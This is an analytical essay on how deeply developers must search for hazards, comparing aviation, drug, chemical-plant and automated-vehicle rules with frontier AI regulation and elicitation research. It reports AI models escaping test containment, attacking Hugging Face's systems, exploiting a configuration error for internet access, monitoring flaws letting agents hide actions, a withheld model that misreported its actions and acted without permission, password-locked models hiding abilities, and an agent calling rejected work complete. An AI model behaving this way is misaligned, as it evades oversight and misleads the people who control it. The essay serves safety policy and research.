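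The search ends when the developer has evidence for every objective. The developer has to explain, test or remove any code that the tests never reached. Nobody claims that the finished software has no errors or that Level A software fails at a known rate. Developers check the code against its requirements, so the standard offers little protection if the requirements themselves are dangerous.

When a hazard's severity sets the depth of every later check, underestimating the severity makes all of those checks too shallow. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. Boeing classed its unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had checked this classification in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that could activate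 the software, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that the same failure would trigger. Faulty sensor readings activated the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

### Medicines: a fixed number of patients

In 1994, drug regulators and companies agreed how many people should take a long-term medicine in the search for hazards. Guideline E1 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug approval, covers medicines for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, such as high blood pressure. Before approval, about 1,500 people should have taken the drug in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for at least a year, at doses meant for normal use.

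The full group of 1,500 mainly serves to find side effects that appear in the first few months, as most do. The six-month group should reveal delayed effects that affect between 0.5 and 5 per cent of patients. A group of 600 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of an effect that occurs in one in 200 patients, and a group of 300 has a 78 per cent chance. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, the guideline allows the company to conclude that the true rate over a year is no more than 3 per cent, by the rule of three.

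Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise side effects that strike fewer than one patient in 1,000. A group of 1,500 patients has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one case of a one-in-1,000 effect, but only a 14 per cent chance if the rate is one in 10,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer the rarer effect. Even if a single case occurs during a trial, researchers may not recognise it as a side effect, because patients have heart attacks and liver disease for many other reasons.

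The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had a side effect that was delayed and easy to mistake for ordinary illness. It went on sale in the United States in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of the drug for another purpose found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those on a placebo. The difference emerged only after 18 months. A group of 100 people followed for a year had almost no chance of showing it.

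ICH E1 calls for more people or longer trials if the drug's benefit is small or there is a specific reason to worry, such as a warning from animal tests or a problem with a similar drug. Vaccines have their own rules, but rotavirus vaccines show how far a known problem in a similar product can raise the requirement. The first American one was tested on about 10,000 infants before approval in 1998. Five developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to prove a connection. Reports of the obstruction accumulated once the vaccine was in wide use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. The risk turned out to be about one in 10,000. For each of the next two rotavirus vaccines, the manufacturer ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to look for that one effect.

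For other rare effects, regulators rely on monitoring after approval. Doctors and patients in Britain can report suspected reactions through the Yellow Card scheme. Such reporting is patchy, so it detects unusual reactions much better than a small increase in a common disease. In the European Union, companies must have a risk management plan that lists the drug's known risks, suspected risks and "missing information", such as how it affects pregnant women if no trial included any. The plan also says how the company will fill the gaps.

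### Automated vehicles: a target for the unknown

Automated vehicle makers have gone furthest in setting an explicit target for unidentified hazards. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may mistake a white lorry for a bright sky. The standard classifies driving situations by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A manufacturer can reproduce the known hazardous situations on a test track or in simulation. For the unknown hazardous ones, it has to decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the remaining risk is probably no greater.

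In practice, the manufacturer turns the acceptable risk into a validation target, such as a distance to drive without hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that accepts one serious incident per 10 million kilometres would need to drive 30 million kilometres without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher. The manufacturer chooses the acceptable risk, and ALARP is among the principles the standard suggests for doing so. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a benchmark for the government's safety principles, which is that authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

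A situation unknown to the manufacturer can still be an ordinary one. In March 2018, before the standard existed, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only if it was near a crossing, because the designers had not allowed for people who cross elsewhere. Test driving would have revealed this eventually, but so would asking people how they cross roads.

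In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate at least that low with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need simulation and other methods.

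The arithmetic still holds, but companies now have far more miles and use them differently. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison with human drivers based on 56.7 million driverless miles. At the human rate, fewer than one death would be expected over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison, so they compared more common crashes. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo's own staff did the study, so outside checks matter, and a low rate of injuries does not guarantee a low rate of deaths. Waymo also updates its software, so slightly different versions drove those miles.

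Waiting for proof also leads to more deaths if the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves argued in a later RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), that allowing automated vehicles when they are only slightly better than people would probably save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Their argument depends on a comparison with an existing danger, since people will keep driving badly whether or not automated vehicles are introduced.

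### How hazard studies fail

A rule about depth does not help if people do the study badly. For *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (HSE research report 151), the Health and Safety Laboratory, HSE's research arm, searched the literature for criticisms of risk assessment and collected 26 examples from HSE's experience. JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency services, reproduces several of the pitfalls in its *Incident Report*. Some assessors missed some of an activity's hazards, or considered the risk from only one activity. Some used a generic assessment where they needed a specific one. Others left out the employees who knew the work, or made poor use of consultants. Some did the assessment to justify a decision already made, and some did nothing with the results.

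More time would cure only a few of these failings. An assessment written to justify a decision would be just as useless at twice the length, because its result cannot change what the company does. The same is true of an assessment that nobody acts on. Rushton and Finch describe a safety report that was distributed only to the company's safety manager and the control room, and they ask how the directors could have read and approved it.

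HSE's guide for assessors gives a similar list for human error. Many safety reports consider only what an operator might forget to do, and not that the operator might do something wrong, break a rule or override a safety feature. They tend to leave out maintenance staff and managers, and to overlook the possibility that a machine and its operator fail at the same time. Some rely on heroic action, such as an operator returning to the control room while suffering from the effects of toxic gas. HSE estimates the human contribution to industrial accidents at up to 80 per cent, and at 50 per cent even in highly automated oil refineries. These reports went wrong because they treated the equipment as the whole system.

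Leathley (2025) writes in *Risk Assessment* that people need to analyse a task before they can identify its hazards, because they will easily miss hazards if they have not defined the task clearly. This advice is hard to apply when a company's product will do almost anything a customer asks.

### What carries over to a general-purpose model

The table sets out the rules side by side.

| Industry | What calls for a deeper study | Who fixes the depth | What ends the search | What it accepts it may miss |
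|---|---|---|---|---|
| British major-hazard sites | A worse possible accident or higher remaining risk | The operator; HSE assesses it | The operator has identified all foreseeable major accidents | Accidents it considers incredible |
| American chemical plants | A listed chemical above a set quantity; a more complex process | The company, under OSHA's standard | The team has analysed the process, for at most five years | Changes since the last study |
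| Aircraft | A more severe failure class | The manufacturer; the regulator must accept it | The developer has met every objective for the software's level | Software errors, at an unknown rate |
| Long-term medicines | A warning from animals or similar drugs; a small benefit | Regulators, through ICH E1 | About 1,500 people have taken the drug, some for six months or a year | Effects in fewer than one patient in 1,000 |
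| Automated vehicles | A more harmful or less controllable hazard | The manufacturer, under ISO 21448 | The vehicle has met its validation target | Unknown situations rarer than the target |

Setting the depth of study by the worst outcome carries over most easily to frontier AI. A developer can ask what would happen if its model had a certain hazard before testing whether it does. The answer depends on how many people will use the model, what tools it will have and who could get hold of it, and the developer knows or decides all of these. Severity classes also work better than multiplication when a loss has no known limit, because a model in the most severe class would require a fixed, demanding list of work, as Level A aircraft software does. Somebody would have to write that list, and given what happened with the 737 MAX, the developer should not be the only one to choose the class.

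HSE's distinction between completeness and depth also applies to frontier AI. A developer could reasonably review a hazard with mild consequences briefly and spend months on elicitation for a severe one, but it could not reasonably leave a foreseeable severe hazard off its list just because it had no budget to test for it.

The HAZOP's stopping rule depends on a diagram that shows every pipe in the plant, and a language model has no equivalent. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from its generators and transformers, but cannot take modern AI apart in this way. They propose that assessors instead work through aspects of the system in order: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of society it could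 affect. The method also requires assessors to write down their assumptions. But no one can show that a list of a model's capabilities is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks will be unforeseeable, and recommend leaving ample margin for them.

The software and permissions around the model do have a design, so a HAZOP is possible there. The New South Wales Department of Planning thinks the method can work outside process plants if the guide words are adapted. The invented hospital connects a model to its booking system so that the model can book appointments. One standard guide word, "as well as", means that the system does what it should and something else. A team applying it to this connection would have to ask what else the model could do with the same access, and one obvious answer would be changing passwords. The developer could run such a study on the connections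 it builds itself, but it would need the hospital's help with the rest.

Five years is much too long between studies of a model that its developer may replace within months. But the American rule exists because an analysis is valid only for the system the team analysed, and that reason still applies. A developer could study a model again when it gets new tools, further training or a new group of customers, and use something like a delta HAZOP to concentrate on what changed.

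A fixed quota like ICH E1's is attractive because anyone can check it, and the same is true of the EU's 20-day testing period for AI models. ICH E1's patient numbers have no equivalent for AI, because a million test conversations cost far less than a trial of 1,500 people and may still leave out the users who matter most. Unlike patients, some users of a model will search for the dose that would poison a stranger. A better practice to borrow from medicine is stating how rare a failure would have to be for tests to miss it. A developer could do this for each serious hazard, and publish its own list of missing information with a plan for filling the gaps.

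A target for unknown hazards is the hardest to transfer to AI. A carmaker can compare its vehicles with human drivers and measure exposure in miles, but a general-purpose model has no single human rate to beat and no common unit of exposure, since a thousand conversations about recipes are not equivalent to a thousand hours of unsupervised work on a company's computers. A developer might manage it for one kind of use at a time. It could set a target for hours of unsupervised work without the model exceeding its permissions, and count minor breaches, as Waymo counts injuries, because serious ones would be too rare to measure. After each significant update, it would have to justify carrying over the old hours or start the count again.

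## What AI rules require at each stage from training to release

No AI rule sets a testing quota as firm as the 1,500 patients in ICH E1. The nearest equivalent is in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to evaluate a model. Most other rules require developers to have a process for finding hazards but let them decide how much work to put into it. The detailed requirements apply just before release, but the incidents that led OpenAI to stop training in 2026 happened before that stage.

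### The EU duty and the American state laws

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to search for hazards in general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect.

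Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may shape expectations outside Europe by serving as a minimum standard of practice. A British court might use the Code by analogy to decide what a competent search includes, though HSE has not recognised it as good practice.

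Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer with more than $500m in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't prescribe tests or a length of testing, and a developer could comply by reporting truthfully that outside evaluators took no part.

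California enforces the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises more testing takes on a heavier legal duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal obligations in California and the EU, and kept its older Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond those obligations. This split limits what California could enforce against OpenAI, though there may also be good administrative reasons for it.

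New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have asked whether the developer had looked hard enough for hazards. The final version instead follows California's model of published frameworks. Illinois has taken up its own frontier AI bill, SB 315. The main question for any such law is whether the state could find that a developer had tested too little even though it had followed its own framework.

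### Before training

Before training starts there is no model to test, but a developer can examine its earlier models, the training data, the tools it plans to give the model and the environment in which the model will run. It can also forecast the new model's abilities from earlier test results. Suppose its last three models, each trained with four times the computing power of the one before, broke into 5, 12 and 25 of the fifty practice networks. By fitting an S-shaped curve to those scores, the developer can expect a fourth model, trained with four times the computing power of the third, to break into about 37. If a model that can break into 30 requires stronger safeguards, the developer can expect the new model to reach that level when its training has used about 1.7 times the computing power of the last one. It should therefore plan a test before that point.

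Extending past scores works only for an ability that somebody has measured in earlier models. There would be no such scores for the password changes in the hospital booking system, so the developer has to find hazards of that kind by other means.

Signatories to the Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and must explain their assumptions. They must also gather information that does not depend on testing a particular model, for example from incident databases, reviews of training data and interviews with experts. The breadth and depth of that research must be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

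Early company frameworks were more exact about checkpoints. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold one.

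*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that the spacing between tests matters because abilities can emerge quickly. It cites research in which models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If a dangerous ability did the same, a developer that tested at every doubling of compute would test at least twice while it emerged. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase would test at least once, and one that waited for a sixfold increase might not test at all.

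### Safety cases for training runs

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already proposed that developers should be able to justify decisions to develop a model as well as to release it.

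卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. The case has to cover three things:

- Alignment training, which means rewarding the behaviour the developer wants. People and AI agents check the training data, and agents repair exercises that a model could pass by cheating.
- Containment. Red-teamers attack the environment that holds the model, and the developer keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
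- Monitoring. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

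The dissent is the most promising part, because it gives someone the job of looking for what the others have missed, like the independent chair of a HAZOP. The monitoring guideline comes closest to setting a detection probability. It calls for high "recall", the share of real cases that a monitor catches. But it gives no figure and covers only known types of misbehaviour, so a monitor could meet it and still miss failures nobody had thought of.

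OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would prove a sufficiently advanced system safe. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it, which would give developers far more data because thwarted attempts are probably more common than successful ones.

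### During training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and can test each one. Under the Code, they must run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. They may define the triggers by time, computing power, stage of development or the tools the model can use, as long as they describe and justify their choices. These evaluations do not have to meet the standards for evaluations before release. If the results are worrying, developers must assess the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

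Company promises are less specific about frequency than the early compute intervals were. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to running evaluations throughout training and deployment, without setting a number of tests. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, provides for public risk reports every three to six months.

The companies also name points at which they will stop or add safeguards. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan for internal governance bodies to review and approve a response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

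Some of these commitments depend on what rivals do. Until February, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises this when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By analogy with HSE's approach, a rival's conduct would not excuse either company.

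OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, each time after a model had escaped its test environment. In July, models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the pause included OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, and the company was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted the reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

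On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Separately, METR, which tests frontier models, and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

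Neither pause resulted from a planned checkpoint. OpenAI learned of the danger because its containment had failed, and it decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. The pauses do not set a standard for other developers, but they are evidence of what is practicable, and OpenAI would now find it hard to argue that stopping to search was impossible.

By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and continuously using its strongest models to attack the containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these changes and acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases.

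According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, OpenAI has also proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a common capability threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other evaluations. Common thresholds would prevent a company from choosing convenient checkpoints. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

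### Before internal use

Staff who start using a new model may connect it to the company's code, messages and internal systems. A limited trial can reveal failures that no test anticipated, as happened with OpenAI's long-horizon model, but it also exposes real systems to those failures.

The rules are weakest for internal use. The Code requires a full assessment before a company puts a model on the market, but not before its own staff use it. Signatories must still run the lighter evaluations, and may keep developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They can therefore judge the risks of internal use acceptable with much less evidence than they would need for release.

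California requires more for internal use than in other areas. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it can decide how thorough those assessments are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

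OpenAI goes further than its legal framework requires. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. In November it gave four outside organisations access to unreleased models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

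General law also applies before release. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relying on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. If the state wins by arguing that the attack was foreseeable, developers could owe more care in testing than SB 53 requires.

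### Before release

A signatory to the Code first lists the systemic risks its model could pose, using what it knows about similar models and past incidents. Whatever the developer's budget, the list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios in which the harm could happen.

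The developer then evaluates the model for each risk. The evaluations must be at least state-of-the-art and include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Capability elicitation must also be at least state-of-the-art and limit the chance that the model deceives its testers. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and must test it the way customers are expected to use it, with equivalent tools. For example, if the developer knows that hospitals have connected similar models to their booking systems and cannot rule out the same use of the new one, it must test the model with comparable access.

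The evaluators must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. They must have adequate computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, though a developer could justify less time for an unusual case and might need much more for a new method.

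Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with the same entitlement to time and access. A developer may go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

It may also go without them for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must know it well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

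- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This saves developers from repeating the full exercise for every small model. But the second condition depends on benchmark scores, which under-elicitation can lower. If a model's ability stays hidden, the model may also miss the outside test that could have revealed it. The Code requires a margin for measurement error, but the developer decides how wide it is. Boeing's simulator checks on the 737 MAX show the risk of letting a quick classification determine how much checking follows.

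After testing, the developer may release the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that understate what the model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, improve its safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code doesn't allow a developer to release a model with an unacceptable risk, even if reducing the risk would cost too much. This resembles the upper limit in British practice, except that developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

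In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal passages quoted by thezvi, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about its actions, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. It was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal, since the model would not have been good for users. The case shows why developers should test how a model behaves as well as what it can do, because a benchmark of ability alone might have shown no problem. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if commercial and safety reasons conflicted, since both favored withholding this model.

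### After release

Under the Code, developers must monitor released models and give outside researchers free access to them, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models applies to this access too. For their most capable models, developers must update their report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules, at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is about to replace it. They must update it sooner if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

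A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is one reason for a developer to reconsider its assessment, even if another company made that model. Other developers of models with comparable cyber abilities may therefore have had to reconsider their own assessments after the Hugging Face attack. Better evaluation methods can also be a reason, so a search that was adequate in January may need repeating in June even though the model hasn't changed.

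The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. Reports from one developer can help others list hazards, but the deadlines start only once a developer knows about an incident, and they do not set how hard it must look for one.

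### Which rules fix an amount

| Rule | Numbers it sets for the search | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 20 business days for an evaluation, as an example; updated reports every six months for the most capable models | Number of testers, computing budget, trigger points, acceptable risk |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | All tests, and whether to use outside evaluators |
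| New York's RAISE Act | None for testing | As in California |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | Tests at every doubling of effective compute | Number and depth of tests |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Risk reports every three to six months | Number and depth of tests |
| OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines | None | The amount of red-teaming and how much monitors must catch |

Even the 20 business days set only how long the testers have. A developer could use two testers or fifty, and could test for all four specified risks at the same time.

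The requirement to match likely misusers may demand more. For its security rules, the Code describes a hostile group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1m on an attack. It doesn't apply that description to elicitation, but a developer could use it there. If several months means three, the group has about 600 working days between them. To match that within 20 business days, a developer would need about 30 testers of similar skill. Finding them would be harder than paying the €1m.

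### How "state of the art" differs from a cost balance

The Code defines best practice as what developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. It places the state of the art beyond that, at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Neither definition mentions cost. The Code requires assessments to be proportionate to the risk, and a developer may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule the risk out. The Code also offers smaller companies simpler ways to comply, whereas HSE ignores a dutyholder's size and finances.

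Either standard can require more than the other. In the earlier worked case, a developer with the better test could stop after six rounds at a factor of ten. If that test were the state of the art, a signatory to the Code would have to use it whatever it cost, but the Code would not clearly require the fifth or sixth round. If every developer had only the weaker test, a signatory could meet the state of the art by using it. Under reasonable practicability, the developer would still have to explain why it had not built a better one. The Code encourages such improvements but does not require them.

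German law has a stricter standard than either. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered the licensing of a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, under a statute that required precautions to match the state of "science and technology". The court held that operators had to take the precautions considered necessary in light of the latest science, and that the authorities could not grant a licence if engineers did not yet know how to build them. For testing, the Code requires only the best existing methods. But under its rule on acceptable risk, a developer that has used those methods and still cannot judge a risk acceptable must not release the model.

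## How hard to try to bring out what a model can do

Under the EU's code, developers must try to bring out a model's capabilities with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it. The code leaves developers to decide how many tools, attempts and computing hours that takes. These choices can change a test result as much as switching to a newer model.

Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 50 practice networks with the tools, prompts and time that the testers allowed. It may have failed on the other 38 because it lacked the skill, or because it ran out of time, needed a tool it didn't have or misread the instructions. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a measured success rate as a fact about one combination of model, tasks, environment, supporting software and budget, rather than a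 fixed property of the model.

Elicitation can also overstate ability. Testers who keep rewriting their prompts until the model passes may end up with wording that works only on those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using a few tasks for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the rest for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. With fifty practice networks, that might mean 3 for exploring, 35 for tuning and 12 for the final test. If the model then broke into 6 of those 12, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. Careful elicitation therefore needs a large supply of tasks.

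### Early studies of under-elicitation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published work on post-training enhancements, which they sorted into five types: giving a model tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, building a scaffold (software that feeds results back to the model and keeps it working), picking the best of several answers, and producing better data for further training (fine-tuning). They compared the enhancements by estimating how much more computing power in training would have brought the same improvement. Most enhancements matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

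The developer in the earlier forecasting example expected to need stronger safeguards once it had trained a model with 1.7 times the computing power used for its last one. A typical enhancement could make the last model more capable than that without new training. This assumes that gains on the benchmarks in the review carry over to breaking into networks. They may not, because Davidson and colleagues found that different enhancements help with different tasks.

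In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether elicitation can recover an ability that a model hides. They trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to restore the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore it completely, and sometimes restored other abilities they had locked with different passwords. Where they could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable if nobody can write good demonstrations, for example because the hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

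### More tokens, more attempts

Recent experiments have concentrated on computing budgets, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. The experiments gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model tried each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without, and could keep submitting new answers either way. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

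| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting answers | Gain from splitting the larger budget into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1m and 10m | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 and 5m | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3m and 10m | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
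| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16m and 30m | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 and 10m | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The last row shows how testers can mistake a weak method for a limit of the model. A budget more than 600 times larger barely changed the HealthBench score, but letting the model try again or start afresh made a larger difference. This comparison is rough because the columns for that benchmark use slightly different scoring. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

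McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right. This is generous, since someone who can't check the answers wouldn't know which one to use. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The generous rule suits break-ins better, because an attacker can tell whether an attack has worked.

A large budget also does not help if the model leaves it unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each had a research project to complete, and both used less than half of their main budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work. Testers therefore have to check how much of its budget a model used before they treat a low score as the best it can do.

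### AISI's cyber ranges

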